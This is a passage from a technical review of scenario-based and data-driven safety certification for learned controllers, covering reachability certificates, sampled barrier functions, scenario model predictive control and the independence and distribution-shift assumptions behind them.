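3. If any run fails, raise c to the highest value of W̃ among the failed starting states and go back to step 2.
4. If no run fails, stop.

Their systems have no random disturbances, so a scenario is just a starting state, and V is the share of the certified region's volume from which the learned controller fails. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶ they used N = 75,683.

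Only the last batch certifies the result, and the batches are large enough to allow for repeated testing. The zero-failure bound requires 36,823 states, and a set with V above 0.001 would pass a batch of 75,683 with probability at most about 10⁻³³. The procedure usually stopped after three or four rounds.

The largest example had nine states, the positions and headings of three cars that must not collide. The correction removed 26% of the region that the network had classified as safe. In a million new tests on the remaining region, the failure rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, 200 times lower than the permitted 0.001. A six-state rocket landing example had the same failure rate.

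Such a low rate indicates that the method excludes too many safe states. The single failed state with the highest W̃ determines c for the whole state space. In a deliberately undertrained network for one car, the errors were concentrated around one heading, but the correction shrank the safe region for all headings. Splitting the states into ten groups by predicted risk, each with its own c, enlarged the certified region by 35%.

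In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) allow some sampled states to fail. They fix c, count the k failures among N states and apply the binomial condition. For the three cars, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states failed at one level, which gives V ≤ 0.026% with β = 10⁻¹⁶. Allowing no failures gives V ≤ 0.001% but reduces the certified volume from 0.81 to 0.56. Lin and Bansal describe the change from 99.999% to 99.974% safety as a small decrease, but it makes the permitted failure rate 26 times higher. Correcting for the comparison of 1,000 levels raises β to 10⁻¹³, which is still negligible.

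Tolerating failures doesn't help if the network ranks the states badly. Lin and Bansal therefore retrain it on simulated outcomes and verify it again. With ε = 10⁻⁴, this raised the certified volume from 0.782 to 0.800 for the cars and from 0.334 to 0.366 for the rocket. In a harder version of the landing problem, with no-go zones beside the landing pad, retraining raised the certified volume from zero to 0.19.

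### Verifying small regions during the flight

*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) combines a rough certificate computed in advance with more precise checks during the flight. Its example is a simulated race with 12 states, in which one drone must overtake another without entering its downwash.

The advance certificate is computed from 158 sampled pairs of nearby starting states. The largest drift between the two trajectories of any pair under the same inputs becomes a safety margin around simulated trajectories. When the drone is outside the region certified in advance, the system draws a ball around the nearest point on the region's boundary. It simulates the learned controller from 158 random states in the ball, shrinks the ball to exclude any failures, and repeats until every simulation in a batch succeeds. If the drone is inside a certified region, the learned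 controller flies it. Otherwise, a slower planner tries to steer it back into one.

Across 500 starting states, the combination of the learned controller and the planner succeeded more often than either alone. But the guarantees are weak, with ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, because Smith and colleagues wanted to keep N small enough for use in flight. The computation still took 126 milliseconds per control step on average, longer than the 100-millisecond step.

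The difference between a set and a tube also affects the advance certificate. Smith and colleagues bound the drift separately at each time step, each with ε = 0.1, but claim the same ε for the whole run. A joint bound over 30 steps has d = 30 and would need 739 pairs by their formula. Repeatedly shrinking the ball is less of a problem, although they leave its certification to future work. A ball with V above 0.1 passes a batch with probability at most 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the total risk of a false claim stays below 0.001 even over 10,000 batches.

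Smith and colleagues point out that their ε applies to states drawn from the sampling distributions, not to the states the drone visits in a race. The drone does not enter the ball at a random point, so if its route always passes through the same unsafe tenth of the ball, it can fail every time even though the certificate is correct.

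## Barrier and Lyapunov functions checked at sampled states

An engineer can prove that a system is safe by finding a function of the state that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones and that no step of the system can increase. This avoids computing which states the system can reach. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys a few hundred articles, many of which construct such functions from data instead of a model.

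### What the functions prove

Let f now stand for the whole closed loop, so that xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ), and leave out disturbances for the moment. A barrier function B assigns a number to every state such that

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state,
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state,
- B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) at every state.

A run starts with B at or below zero, and the third inequality ensures that no single step increases B, so the run never reaches an unsafe state. If safety matters only for T steps, B may rise a little. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) lets B rise at each step by less than 1/T of the gap between its highest value on the starting states and its lowest value on the unsafe states.

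Under mild continuity conditions, a Lyapunov function proves stability, meaning that every run of the system converges to a target state. The function is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases with every step from any other state.

When disturbances are random, a barrier function B gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. Suppose that B is never negative, that it is at most 1 on the starting states and at least b on the unsafe ones, and that its expected value after a step never exceeds its current value. Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1/b.

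As Samari and colleagues point out, failing to find a barrier function generally proves nothing, because the system may be safe anyway.

### The search as a scenario program

To search for B, the engineer fixes a template

B(x) = a₁p₁(x) + … + a_d p_d(x),

where the pⱼ are known functions, such as products of the coordinates, and the coefficients aⱼ are the decision variables. At a given state x, the third inequality becomes

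Σⱼ aⱼ · (pⱼ(f(x)) − pⱼ(x)) ≤ 0,

which is linear in the coefficients however complicated f is. The engineer doesn't need a formula for f, only the observed next state. The first two inequalities do not involve f at all, so checking them takes no data from the system.

Here a scenario is a single state together with its successor, and the search for the function's coefficients is a linear scenario program. *Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) uses this approach for systems with random disturbances and applies it to a model of room temperature. The convex scenario theorem applies to the solution. A polynomial of degree 4 in six variables has 210 coefficients, so by the explicit formula 44,303 sampled states are enough for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵.

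V is then the probability that a state drawn from the sampling distribution violates the third inequality. The hard part is turning this statement about states into one about runs.

### A small region that every run enters

Suppose a vehicle moves in a square with sides of length 1, and its controller halves the distance to the centre at every step. It starts within 0.3 of the centre, and every point more than 0.4 away is unsafe. The function

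B(x) = (distance to the centre) − 0.35

satisfies all three inequalities, with one exception. Within 0.01 of the centre, a fault throws the vehicle into a corner of the square.

The faulty disk covers 0.03% of the square. If the engineer proposes B in advance and checks it at 1,146 uniformly drawn states, there is a 70% chance that none of them lies in the disk. The engineer then correctly claims that the inequality holds on at least 99% of the square. But every run enters the disk within five steps and crashes on the next step.

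The sampling distribution weights states by area, while the closed loop concentrates on the states to which the controller steers it. If the system's probability of being in any region at any step were at most C times that region's probability under the sampling distribution, the probability of meeting a violation within T steps would be at most C·T·ε. Even with C = 1, this bound is 64% for a 64-step flight and ε = 0.01. In the example, C grows by a factor of 4 at each step, because halving all distances shrinks the area of possible positions to a quarter. In n dimensions the factor is 2ⁿ. C grows faster still if the controller brings the system to its target more quickly.

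### Extending the inequality to every state

One repair uses a limit on how fast the inequality can change between neighbouring states. Nejati, Lavaei and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Formal verification of unknown discrete- and continuous-time systems*, and Rickard and colleagues restate their theorem. Write g(x) = B(f(x)) − B(x), and let L be a Lipschitz constant of g, meaning that g changes by at most L times the distance between two states. The argument has four steps:

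1. Require g(xᵢ) ≤ −η at every sampled state, for some margin η > 0.
2. By the scenario theorem, the states with g(x) > −η have probability at most ε, with confidence 1 − β.
3. Choose r so large that every ball of radius r around a state has a probability above ε. The states with g(x) > −η cannot fill such a ball, so every state x has a neighbour x′ within distance r with g(x′) ≤ −η.
4. Therefore g(x) ≤ −η + L·r, and if η ≥ L·r, the third inequality holds everywhere.

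The conclusion no longer contains ε. With confidence 1 − β, B is a true barrier function and every run is safe.

Like enlarging a reachable set, the third step needs many samples because small balls have tiny probabilities in high dimensions. If the unit cube in six dimensions is divided into cells of side 0.1, each cell has probability 10⁻⁶ under uniform sampling. Hitting one particular cell with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵ then takes about 11.5 million samples, and hitting all one million cells with the same confidence takes about 25.3 million. Two points in the same cell can still be 0.245 apart, so the margin has to be 0.245·L. Halving the side of the cells multiplies the number of samples by about 64.

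Random sampling has no obvious advantage here. An engineer who can start the system at random states throughout the cube can usually also start it at chosen states. A grid with one point at the centre of each cell needs only a million states, halves the required margin and involves no β.

Rickard and colleagues applied the method to a DC motor with two states. They needed 257,149 samples to find a barrier function with 99% confidence. For a system with four states, they calculated that even 10¹⁹ samples would guarantee a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰.

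The engineer also has to know L, which depends on B and therefore on the coefficients that the program is solving for. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) notes this circularity for quadratic barrier functions. It also describes how to estimate L from data by computing slopes between pairs of sampled states and fitting an extreme-value distribution to the largest ones. The parameter β doesn't cover errors in that estimate, which are most likely where the samples missed something. In the vehicle example, g jumps at the edge of the faulty disk, so no finite L exists, but samples that all lie outside the disk would give an estimate of about 0.5.

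### Switched linear systems

Knowledge of the system's structure can replace the Lipschitz constant. A switched linear system multiplies its state at each step by one of m matrices. In the black-box version, the engineer knows neither the matrices nor which one was applied at a given step. Kenanian, Balkan and colleagues (2019), in *Data driven stability analysis of black-box switched linear systems*, look for a quadratic Lyapunov function xᵀQx using single steps observed from random states on the unit sphere. Let γ be a factor such that every observed step shrinks √(xᵀQx) to at most γ times its previous value.

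Because the dynamics are linear, scaling a state scales its successor by the same factor, so the sphere represents all states. The size of the successor is also a convex function of the state, so a limit that holds at several states also holds at every point between them. If the violating states take up only a small share of the sphere, the remaining states surround a ball of some radius r just below 1. The shrinking factor is then at most γ/r for every state and every matrix. If γ/r is below 1, the system is stable under any order of switching, with confidence 1 − β.

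The condition is still much stricter in high dimensions. In the most favourable case, where Q is the identity, with two equally likely matrices and ε = 0.01, the violating states for one matrix cover at most 2% of the sphere. In two dimensions r is then 0.9995, which barely changes the bound. In twelve dimensions it is about 0.63, so every observed step would have to shrink the state by at least 37%.

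### Sampling whole trajectories

The other general repair is to make each scenario a complete run. Rickard and colleagues draw N random starting states, record the run from each, and train a neural network B to satisfy the step inequality at every step of every run. V is now the probability that a new run violates the inequality at any step. A run that satisfies it at every step is safe, so the probability of an unsafe run is at most V. This bound applies directly to runs, and the method needs no Lipschitz constant. In the vehicle example, the first recorded run would reveal the fault.

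The bound on V comes from compression, as in the Pick-to-Learn algorithm. During training, the method keeps a list of trajectories and normally follows the gradient of the worst one on it. If another trajectory has at least as large an error and its gradient points the opposite way, the method follows that gradient instead and adds the trajectory to the list. If the final network still violates the inequality on some trajectories, the method sets the listed trajectories aside and trains again on the rest. Every trajectory on the list or set aside counts towards k.

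For the DC motor, 1,000 trajectories and less than a second of computing gave V ≤ 1% with 99% confidence. For the system with four states, they gave V ≤ 2.04% with β = 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to k = 2. For the one with eight states, the bound on V was about 1.9%. Comparing 1,000 trajectories with the Lipschitz method's 257,149 samples somewhat overstates the trajectory method's advantage, because each trajectory contains many steps and the Lipschitz method certifies all runs rather than 99% of them.

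It is less clear what the barrier function contributes. An engineer who has 1,000 trajectories can simply check whether each one is safe and apply the binomial condition. Rickard and colleagues made this comparison on a system with two states, over 100 steps and with β = 10⁻⁵:

| Requirement | Limit on V, neural certificate | Training time | Limit on V, direct check | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
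| Reach the goal | 2.6% | 4.4 hours | 1.1% | 2.5 seconds |
| Avoid the unsafe set | 4.4% | 2.1 hours | 1.1% | 6.0 seconds |
| Both | 3.5% | 4.1 hours | 1.1% | 6.0 seconds |
| Avoid a larger unsafe set | 38.7% | 9.0 hours | 3.8% | 4.4 seconds |

In the last row, about 1.3% of runs are actually unsafe, and the method had to set aside many trajectories before the network fitted the rest. The direct check is better in every row. Rickard and colleagues accept this difference in exchange for a certificate, which they hope to use for designing controllers. The certificate also covers only the sampled horizon of 100 steps, whereas a function that satisfies the inequalities at every state proves safety for all time, which is a main attraction of barrier functions.

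### Invariant sets and one-step certificates

Some recent work still checks only sampled states but gives a weaker guarantee. In *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) look for a set S from which some input keeps the system inside S for one more step. They define the boundary of S as a level set of a polynomial, whose coefficients they find with a linear scenario program. If S occupies a fraction P(S) of the safe region, then with confidence 1 − β such an input exists for at least a fraction 1 − ε/P(S) of the states in S.

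Their largest example has 12 states. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻²⁰, 27,611 sampled states were enough. The resulting set fills 79% of the safe region, and the guarantee covers 98.7% of its states. The method's complexity is independent of the dimension, as they describe it, only if the number of coefficients is fixed. An example with two states also needed 27,611 samples, because a polynomial of degree 12 in two variables has 91 coefficients, the same number as a polynomial of degree 2 in twelve variables. A polynomial of degree 12 in twelve variables has 2.7 million coefficients and would need about 540 million samples.

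*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) adds random disturbances. A scenario is a state and one disturbance, and the program bounds the joint probability of a violation by 0.0025. If more than 5% of states had a violation probability above 5%, the joint probability would exceed 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. At least 95% of states therefore stay safe for one step with probability at least 95%. With β = 10⁻⁶, this took 15,053 samples for a two-dimensional system and 63,053 for a six-dimensional one. The number of coefficients here doubles with each added dimension, so twelve dimensions would need about 3.3 million samples. In a seven-dimensional example, the program found no certificate from 114,253 samples. A variant that limits the expected value of B succeeded with 28,564 states and 340 disturbances for each.

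Both papers propose reapplying the one-step guarantee at every step. They argue that the sampling distribution doesn't have to match the states the system visits, because it only measures the volume of the set. In the vehicle example, however, 99.9% of the states in the disk of radius 0.35 around the centre pass the one-step test, yet every run leaves the disk by the sixth step. Wu, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover every trajectory, and that longer horizons typically require Lipschitz constants.

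They also question several earlier proofs for stochastic systems, including the one in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*. Those proofs use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the error in estimating an expected value of B from samples. This step needs further justification because the engineer chose B using the same samples.

### Neural certificates with a re-optimized last layer

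Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, apply the convex theorem to a neural barrier function. They train the network in the usual way, then freeze every layer except the last. The output is linear in the last layer's weights, so the frozen layers serve as the functions pⱼ in the template. A linear scenario program, which must use freshly sampled states, then chooses the last layer's weights again to make the level b on the unsafe states as high as possible.

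Re-optimizing was necessary because, in all six test problems, the originally trained network violated an inequality on at least one sampled state. With a million samples and β = 10⁻⁹, the linear program gave ε between 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The hardest problem had ten dimensions and took 94 seconds. By the explicit formula, these values of ε imply last layers with fewer than 50 weights.

Kong and colleagues also trained networks with a loss function that bounds the worst violation in every cell of a partition of the state space. Once this loss reaches zero, the inequalities hold everywhere. The method scaled to five dimensions, where it needed 342,208 cells and almost 32 hours.

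The ten-dimensional certificate gives a probability above 0.9999 of reaching the goal without entering the unsafe set. Kong and colleagues make clear that this figure holds only if the inequalities are also satisfied in the region that the scenario program leaves unchecked. They call that region very small, which is true of its volume, but a region with little volume can still be wide in ten dimensions. A cube containing a share of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ of the domain's volume is 41% as wide as the domain in every direction, so trajectories could easily pass through it.

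## Scenario-based model predictive control with learned models

A controller can also solve a scenario program at every step while it runs. This is a form of model predictive control (MPC), which plans the inputs for the next H steps (the horizon), applies only the first, and then plans again from the newly measured state. If a gust pushes the drone sideways, the next plan starts from the drone's new position.

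Under random disturbances, the chance constraint on a plan is that the predicted state leaves its limits during the next H steps with probability at most ε. Scenario MPC replaces this constraint with N sampled disturbance sequences, each H steps long. It simulates the same plan under every sequence and requires all N trajectories to stay within the limits. If the model is linear, each predicted state is a linear function of the planned inputs plus a constant, so convex limits give a convex program. Calafiore and Fagiano, in *Robust Model Predictive Control via Scenario Optimization*, note that this holds however the uncertainty enters the model's matrices. (The convex scenario theorem also needs a cost that does not depend on the sampled scenarios, such as the cost of an undisturbed run. Several of the controllers below average the cost over the same scenarios and would strictly need a separate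 sample for it.)

A plan with two inputs and a horizon of ten has d = 20 variables. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, the theorem requires 4,491 scenarios. The controller then has to keep 44,910 predicted states within their limits and draw new scenarios for the next step.

### Fewer variables and a weaker claim

*The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues, 2013) reduces this number by exploiting the fact that the controller applies only the first input of each plan. Every state the system actually visits is therefore the first predicted state of some plan. In the 20-variable plan, only the first two inputs affect that state.

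The support rank ρ of a constraint is the number of independent directions in the decision space that can affect it. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) proves that a chance constraint contributes at most ρ support constraints, regardless of how many variables the program has. The first-step constraint therefore needs only the sample size for d = 2. With ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁵, this lowers N from 438 to 136, and a longer horizon no longer increases N.

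Bounding the average violation probability, instead of bounding the probability with high confidence, also reduces the number of scenarios needed. The average first-step violation probability is at most ρ/(N + 1), so 19 scenarios are enough to keep it at or below 10%. This bound holds from any state, so the expected share of time steps with a violation is also at most 10% for a run of any length. Over an infinitely long run, the actual share is at most 10% with probability 1.

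Schildbach and colleagues tested this on a simulated system with two states, two inputs and a horizon of five. With 19 scenarios per step, the state violated its limits in 9.87% of 10,000 steps. Earlier scenario methods needed about 400 scenarios and produced violations in about 0.05% of steps, so they were far more cautious than required.

An average over time is suitable for room temperatures or the wear on wind turbine blades, two of their examples, because an occasional violation does little harm. It is unsuitable for a drone near a wall, since a 10% average would allow 6.4 steps with violations in a 64-step flight. Single steps can also be much riskier than the average. With 19 scenarios, the probability that V exceeds 20% at a given step can be up to 8.3%.

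### One plan and the running system

The guarantee for the 20-variable plan applies to a drone that flies all ten steps as planned. Under MPC, the drone follows only the first step of each plan. The guarantee covers that step, so each step fails with probability at most 0.01, but over a 64-step flight these probabilities can add up to 0.64. Each step also uses a new sample, so the probability that at least one of the 64 bounds is false can reach 64β.

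Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, bound the probability that the whole trajectory stays within its limits. This probability changes during the run. A flight with a 95% chance of success at take-off has a higher chance after a calm minute and a lower one after a strong gust, even if the controller does nothing wrong. Because the controller can't keep the probability at 95% at every moment, Wang and Gros preserve it only on average.

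An engineer can also treat the whole predictive controller as fixed and test it on fresh runs, with the controller's own random draws included in each scenario. Then 1,146 flights without a failure give V ≤ 0.01 per flight with β = 10⁻⁵, even if the planner uses few scenarios.

### Will the next problem have a solution?

An MPC scheme is recursively feasible if a solution at one step ensures that there is also one at the next, whatever happens in between. Scenario MPC generally lacks this property. The real gust may be stronger than any in the sample and leave the drone too close to a wall, and moving too fast, to stop in time. The next scenario program then has no solution, and the controller has no input to apply. Schildbach and colleagues assume that the program always has a solution. As a practical remedy, they mention soft constraints, which let the planner exceed a limit for a penalty,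 so that it always finds an input, though that input may be unsafe.

In *Stochastic MPC with Offline Uncertainty Sampling* (2016), Lorenzen, Dabbene and colleagues draw all the scenarios before the controller runs. For a linear system, each scenario gives linear inequalities in the current state and the planned inputs, and the engineer can delete redundant inequalities in advance.

Using the same scenarios at every step invalidates the usual argument, because past plans based on those scenarios have influenced the current state. Lorenzen and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional input that faces a limit in a random direction. The worst-case limit is a circle, and for ε = 0.1 the input is allowed to be up to about 5% longer than the circle's radius. The sampled limits form a polygon around the circle, and some of its corners may lie beyond the allowed length. When the state is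 far from the target, the best input always lies at a corner. If the controller draws fresh samples at each step, it rarely lands on a bad corner and does so only for that step, but with fixed samples it can get stuck at the same one.

They therefore choose N large enough that every plan satisfying the sampled constraints also satisfies the chance constraint:

N ≥ (5/ε) · (ln(4/β) + d·ln(40/ε)).

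Here d includes the state variables, because the constraints have to work from every state. With two states, the earlier plan has d = 22 and needs about 97,700 scenarios instead of 4,491. The confidence 1 − β holds for all time steps at once, but every step uses the same sample, so if that sample is misleading, the error can affect them all.

Lorenzen and colleagues ensure recursive feasibility by constraining the first input so that, for every possible value of the uncertain parameters, the next state lies in a set from which the controller can always continue. This is a robust requirement, so the engineer has to know bounds on the parameters.

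*Scenario-Based Probabilistic Reachable Sets for Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Hewing and Zeilinger, 2020) doesn't need such bounds. It splits the state into a nominal part, which the planner controls, and an error, which a second, fixed controller keeps small. The planner does not influence the error, so the engineer can simulate the error in advance and compute a probabilistic reachable set for each time step. The planner then keeps the nominal state far enough inside the limits to leave room for these sets.

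Each new plan starts from the nominal state that the previous plan predicted, a technique from *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018). A gust changes the error but not the nominal state, so it can't make the next problem infeasible. The measured state still affects the plan through the cost function.

In a simulated overhead crane in correlated wind, 10,000 sampled wind sequences gave these results over 200 time steps:

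| Limit | Guaranteed probability | Share of 10,000 test runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position and speed | 99.6% | 99.98% |
| Load angle, upper | 90% | 91.2% |
| Load angle, lower | 90% | 94.33% |

The guarantee applies to each time step separately, so most runs could still include a violation at some point. The probability is also calculated at the start, so if the wind has already pushed the load close to its limit, the risk at the next step can be much higher than 10%. *Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2024) extends closed-loop guarantees to nonlinear systems with unbounded noise.

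### When the scenario is a sampled model

So far the engineer knew the model, and only the disturbances or parameters were random. A model learned from data is itself uncertain. A Gaussian process represents this uncertainty as a probability distribution over functions, which is narrow near the data and wide elsewhere. A network ensemble consists of several networks trained on the data, and the spread of their predictions indicates the uncertainty.

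A scenario can be a complete model drawn from the learned distribution. In *Learning Dynamics from Infrequent Output Measurements for Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Control* (2025), each scenario combines possible model parameters with a possible current state, and one plan must satisfy the constraints in every scenario. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) derives how many functions drawn from a Gaussian process are enough to construct a reachable set, and uses the result in a recursively feasible controller. Nonlinear models usually make the program non-convex in the inputs, so the theorem for convex programs does not apply and the engineer needs a bound for non-convex problems.

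With a learned model, the violation probability is the share of models in the learned distribution for which the plan fails. But there is only one real system, and the model's errors about it persist from one step to the next. If a plan fails for 1% of the sampled models and the real system behaves like one of them, the plan may fail every time.

Suppose an overconfident ensemble predicts how hard a car brakes, based on data from speeds up to 10 m/s. At 20 m/s, its predictions have a mean of 8 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², but the brakes overheat at that speed and achieve only 6 m/s². The planner's only decision variable is the latest point at which to brake, so d = 1. It draws 1,146 values from a normal distribution with the ensemble's mean and standard deviation. The lowest is about 7.7 m/s², so the car starts braking about 26 metres before the stop line.

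With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵, this stopping distance is enough for at least 99% of the learned distribution. That guarantee is correct, but the real car needs 33.3 metres to stop, so it crosses the line every time. Drawing a million models would add only about half a metre to the distance. One test of the real car at 20 metres per second would show that the distance is too short.

Planning tends to make such errors worse, because the optimizer looks for plans with good predicted outcomes, including those that look good only because the model is wrong. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, say that earlier ensemble-based safety filters neglected this problem. Their filter computes reachable sets from an ensemble instead of sampling models. It allows only plans that stay where most of the predicted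 variance comes from random noise rather than disagreement among the networks.

This check detects disagreement among the networks but misses errors they all share. If the networks in the braking example also predict random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5, noise accounts for 96% of the variance, and the prediction looks reliable. The theorem of Frauenknecht and colleagues excludes such cases by assuming that wherever the filter relies on the ensemble, the ensemble has negligible bias and does not underestimate the noise. With a simplified version of the method, they report substantially safer exploration than with earlier network-based filters. For Gaussian processes, the survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) still lists closed-loop guarantees among the open challenges.

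### Stored prediction errors as scenarios

Data-enabled predictive control (DeePC) predicts directly from recorded data, without fitting an explicit model. It cuts a recorded experiment into overlapping segments and combines them so that the beginning of the combined segment matches the latest measurements. The rest of the combined segment is the prediction. For a linear system without noise, the prediction is exact if the recorded inputs were varied enough.

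Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, use scenarios to account for prediction errors. As it runs, the controller stores the difference between each measured output and its one-step prediction. A scenario is a sequence of these errors drawn at random, one for each step of the horizon. The controller adds each sequence to its prediction and requires all the resulting predictions to stay within the limits.

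They tested the method in simulation on a linear model of a Boeing 747 and on a nonlinear system of two water tanks, with the target close to the limits:

| | Violations, DeePC | Violations, with scenarios | Tracking error, DeePC | Tracking error, with scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing 747 | 82 | 0 | 0.74 | 1.08 |
| Boeing 747, changing noise | 97 | 11 | 2.27 | 2.46 |
| Two tanks | 397 | 40 | 2.71 | 0.66 |

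For the Boeing, the tracking error is the error in velocity. The aircraft followed its target less closely because it kept a margin from the limits. For the tanks, the stored errors had a systematic offset, which the scenarios helped correct.

These experiments used far fewer scenarios than the theorem requires. The Boeing problem has 961 variables, one for each recorded segment. With ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁶, the explicit formula gives 19,497 scenarios, but the controller used 50, or 25 in the test with changing noise. The tank problem required 3,797, and the controller used 20. Counting all 961 variables in the Boeing problem is conservative, because the limits apply only to 40 predicted outputs. A support rank of 40 would reduce the requirement to 1,077, which is still more than 20 times the number used.

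Even with enough scenarios, the guarantee would apply only to errors drawn from the store, as Zieglmeier and colleagues acknowledge. Since the controller has access to the whole store, it could tighten every limit by the largest stored error, and V would then be exactly zero for errors drawn from it.

The guarantee depends on whether future errors resemble the stored ones. In the first Boeing experiment, the store held 400 errors in two outputs. If the stored and future errors are independent draws from one distribution, the convex theorem applies to the smallest box around the stored errors, which has four parameters. With β = 10⁻⁶, at most about 5.2% of new one-step errors fall outside this box. If the controller tightens its limits by the size of the box and finds a plan, the real output therefore stays within the original limits at the next step with probability at least 94.8%.

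Zieglmeier and colleagues let the controller widen the limits when it would otherwise have no plan, and the guarantee then covers only the widened limits. In the test with changing noise, the controller kept replacing old errors with new ones. Zieglmeier and colleagues state that their theorem does not apply in that case, because the errors no longer come from a fixed distribution.

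## The assumptions: independent samples, an unchanging distribution and a faithful simulator

A certificate applies a theorem to a machine, so it is only as good as the theorem's assumptions are for that machine. For a drone that an engineer tests in a simulator, the argument goes as follows:

1. The N scenarios are independent draws from one distribution P.
2. The scenarios that the drone will meet in use also come from P.
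3. Whenever the real drone would fail in a scenario, the simulated drone fails in it too.
4. The engineer fixed the controller before drawing the scenarios and tested it on them once.
5. Therefore, with confidence 1 − β, the real drone fails in at most a share ε of its flights.

β covers only the risk of an unlucky sample. If one of the four premises is false, the conclusion can be badly wrong even with β = 10⁻²⁰. Going from a small ε to "the drone is safe" also assumes that all failures matter equally and that nobody chooses the scenarios on purpose.

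### How many scenarios are in the data?

The quadrotor test in the opening section recorded no collisions in 288 runs, but the runs used only 24 maps. If the safety filter handles one map badly, several of the 12 runs on that map will probably fail together. A cautious engineer can treat each map as one scenario, which fails if any of its runs fails. With N = 24 and β = 0.05, the zero-failure bound is then 11.7% of new maps, compared with 1.0% of new runs if all 288 runs are treated as independent.

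Consecutive time steps of one run are even more closely linked. Suppose an engineer has a single long flight and checks at every step whether the tracking error is below a limit. Lee and Matni (2024), in *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction*, study how much such data are worth when the system gradually forgets its past. They measure forgetting with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same event:

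D(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A.

Let μ(n) be the average distance between the distribution of the state n steps ahead, given the history so far, and the system's long-run distribution. The system is mixing if μ(n) goes to zero as n grows. (The usual name for μ is the β-mixing coefficient, which has nothing to do with the confidence parameter.)

Their blocking technique looks at every n-th step only. If this leaves m steps, the probability of any event involving them differs by at most m·μ(n) from what it would be for m independent draws. For a limit fixed in advance, the zero-failure bound then becomes

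(1 − ε)ᵐ + m·μ(n) ≤ β.

For a stable linear system with Gaussian noise, μ(n) ≤ Γρⁿ, where Γ is a constant and ρ is the factor by which the slowest-fading part of a disturbance shrinks at each step. If ρ = 0.9, Γ = 10, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, then m = 1,215 and n = 206 are enough, so the flight must last about 250,000 steps to give the same guarantee as 1,146 independent draws.

Part of this loss comes from the method of proof. When estimating the average of a one-dimensional state with ρ = 0.9, about 19 steps give as much information as one independent draw, not 206. Lee and Matni give a second analysis that uses every step, but its bound includes an error term for the difference between the next step's failure probability and the average over past steps. That term may not shrink as the flight gets longer.

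The bigger problem is that the engineer has to know μ. Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, notes that mixing coefficients are hard to estimate in practice, and claims to avoid them by proving that the standard VC bounds hold unchanged for dependent data. This can't be right in general. Suppose that half of all scenarios make a controller fail, and the sample consists of one random scenario repeated a million times. Half the time the controller passes all million tests, even though V = 0.5. The proof assumes that replacing individual scenarios with independent copies leaves their joint distribution unchanged, which is false when the scenarios depend on one another.

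Some dependence between samples remains no matter how long the engineer waits between flights. If the test drone has an unusually good motor, for example, every step of every flight benefits from it. The usual fix is to start each run independently and count it as one sample. For a claim about a whole fleet, the engineer also has to draw the drones at random.

### When the distribution changes

Suppose that the recorded flights come from P but the drone will fly under a different distribution Q. For a given controller θ, let F be the set of scenarios in which it fails. Then

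V under Q = Q(F) = P(F) + (Q(F) − P(F)) ≤ V under P + D(P, Q).

If the certificate gives V ≤ 0.01 and the distance is 0.05, the drone fails in at most 6% of flights under Q. The confidence is still 1 − β, because the inequality holds for every F, including one that depends on the sample.

The bound can be nearly exact. Suppose the drone fails in 1% of April flights. In December, 5% of flights meet icing, which never occurs in April and always makes the drone crash, and the rest are like April flights. The distance between the April and December distributions is then 0.05, so the bound is 0.01 + 0.05 = 6%, and V in December is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 5.95%. More April data would hardly help, because even a certificate for ε = 0.001 would only lower the bound to 5.1%.

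Shifting the mean of one normally distributed gust by an eighth of its standard deviation is enough to produce a distance of 0.05. But a scenario contains 64 gusts, and if they are independent and the weather shifts all their means by that much, the distance between the two distributions of whole flights is about 0.38. The limit on V is then 39%, even though the distribution of each gust has changed only slightly.

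Vincent and colleagues use a less demanding measure that compares only the distributions of the cost of a run. It is the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest amount by which the probability of exceeding any given cost is higher in reality than in the simulator. This distance is never larger than D, and adding it to ε gives a valid limit for a requirement on the cost. The engineer still has to estimate the distance, and a standard inequality shows that doing so to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 600 real runs. If none of those runs failed, they would support V ≤ 0.5% without any simulator.

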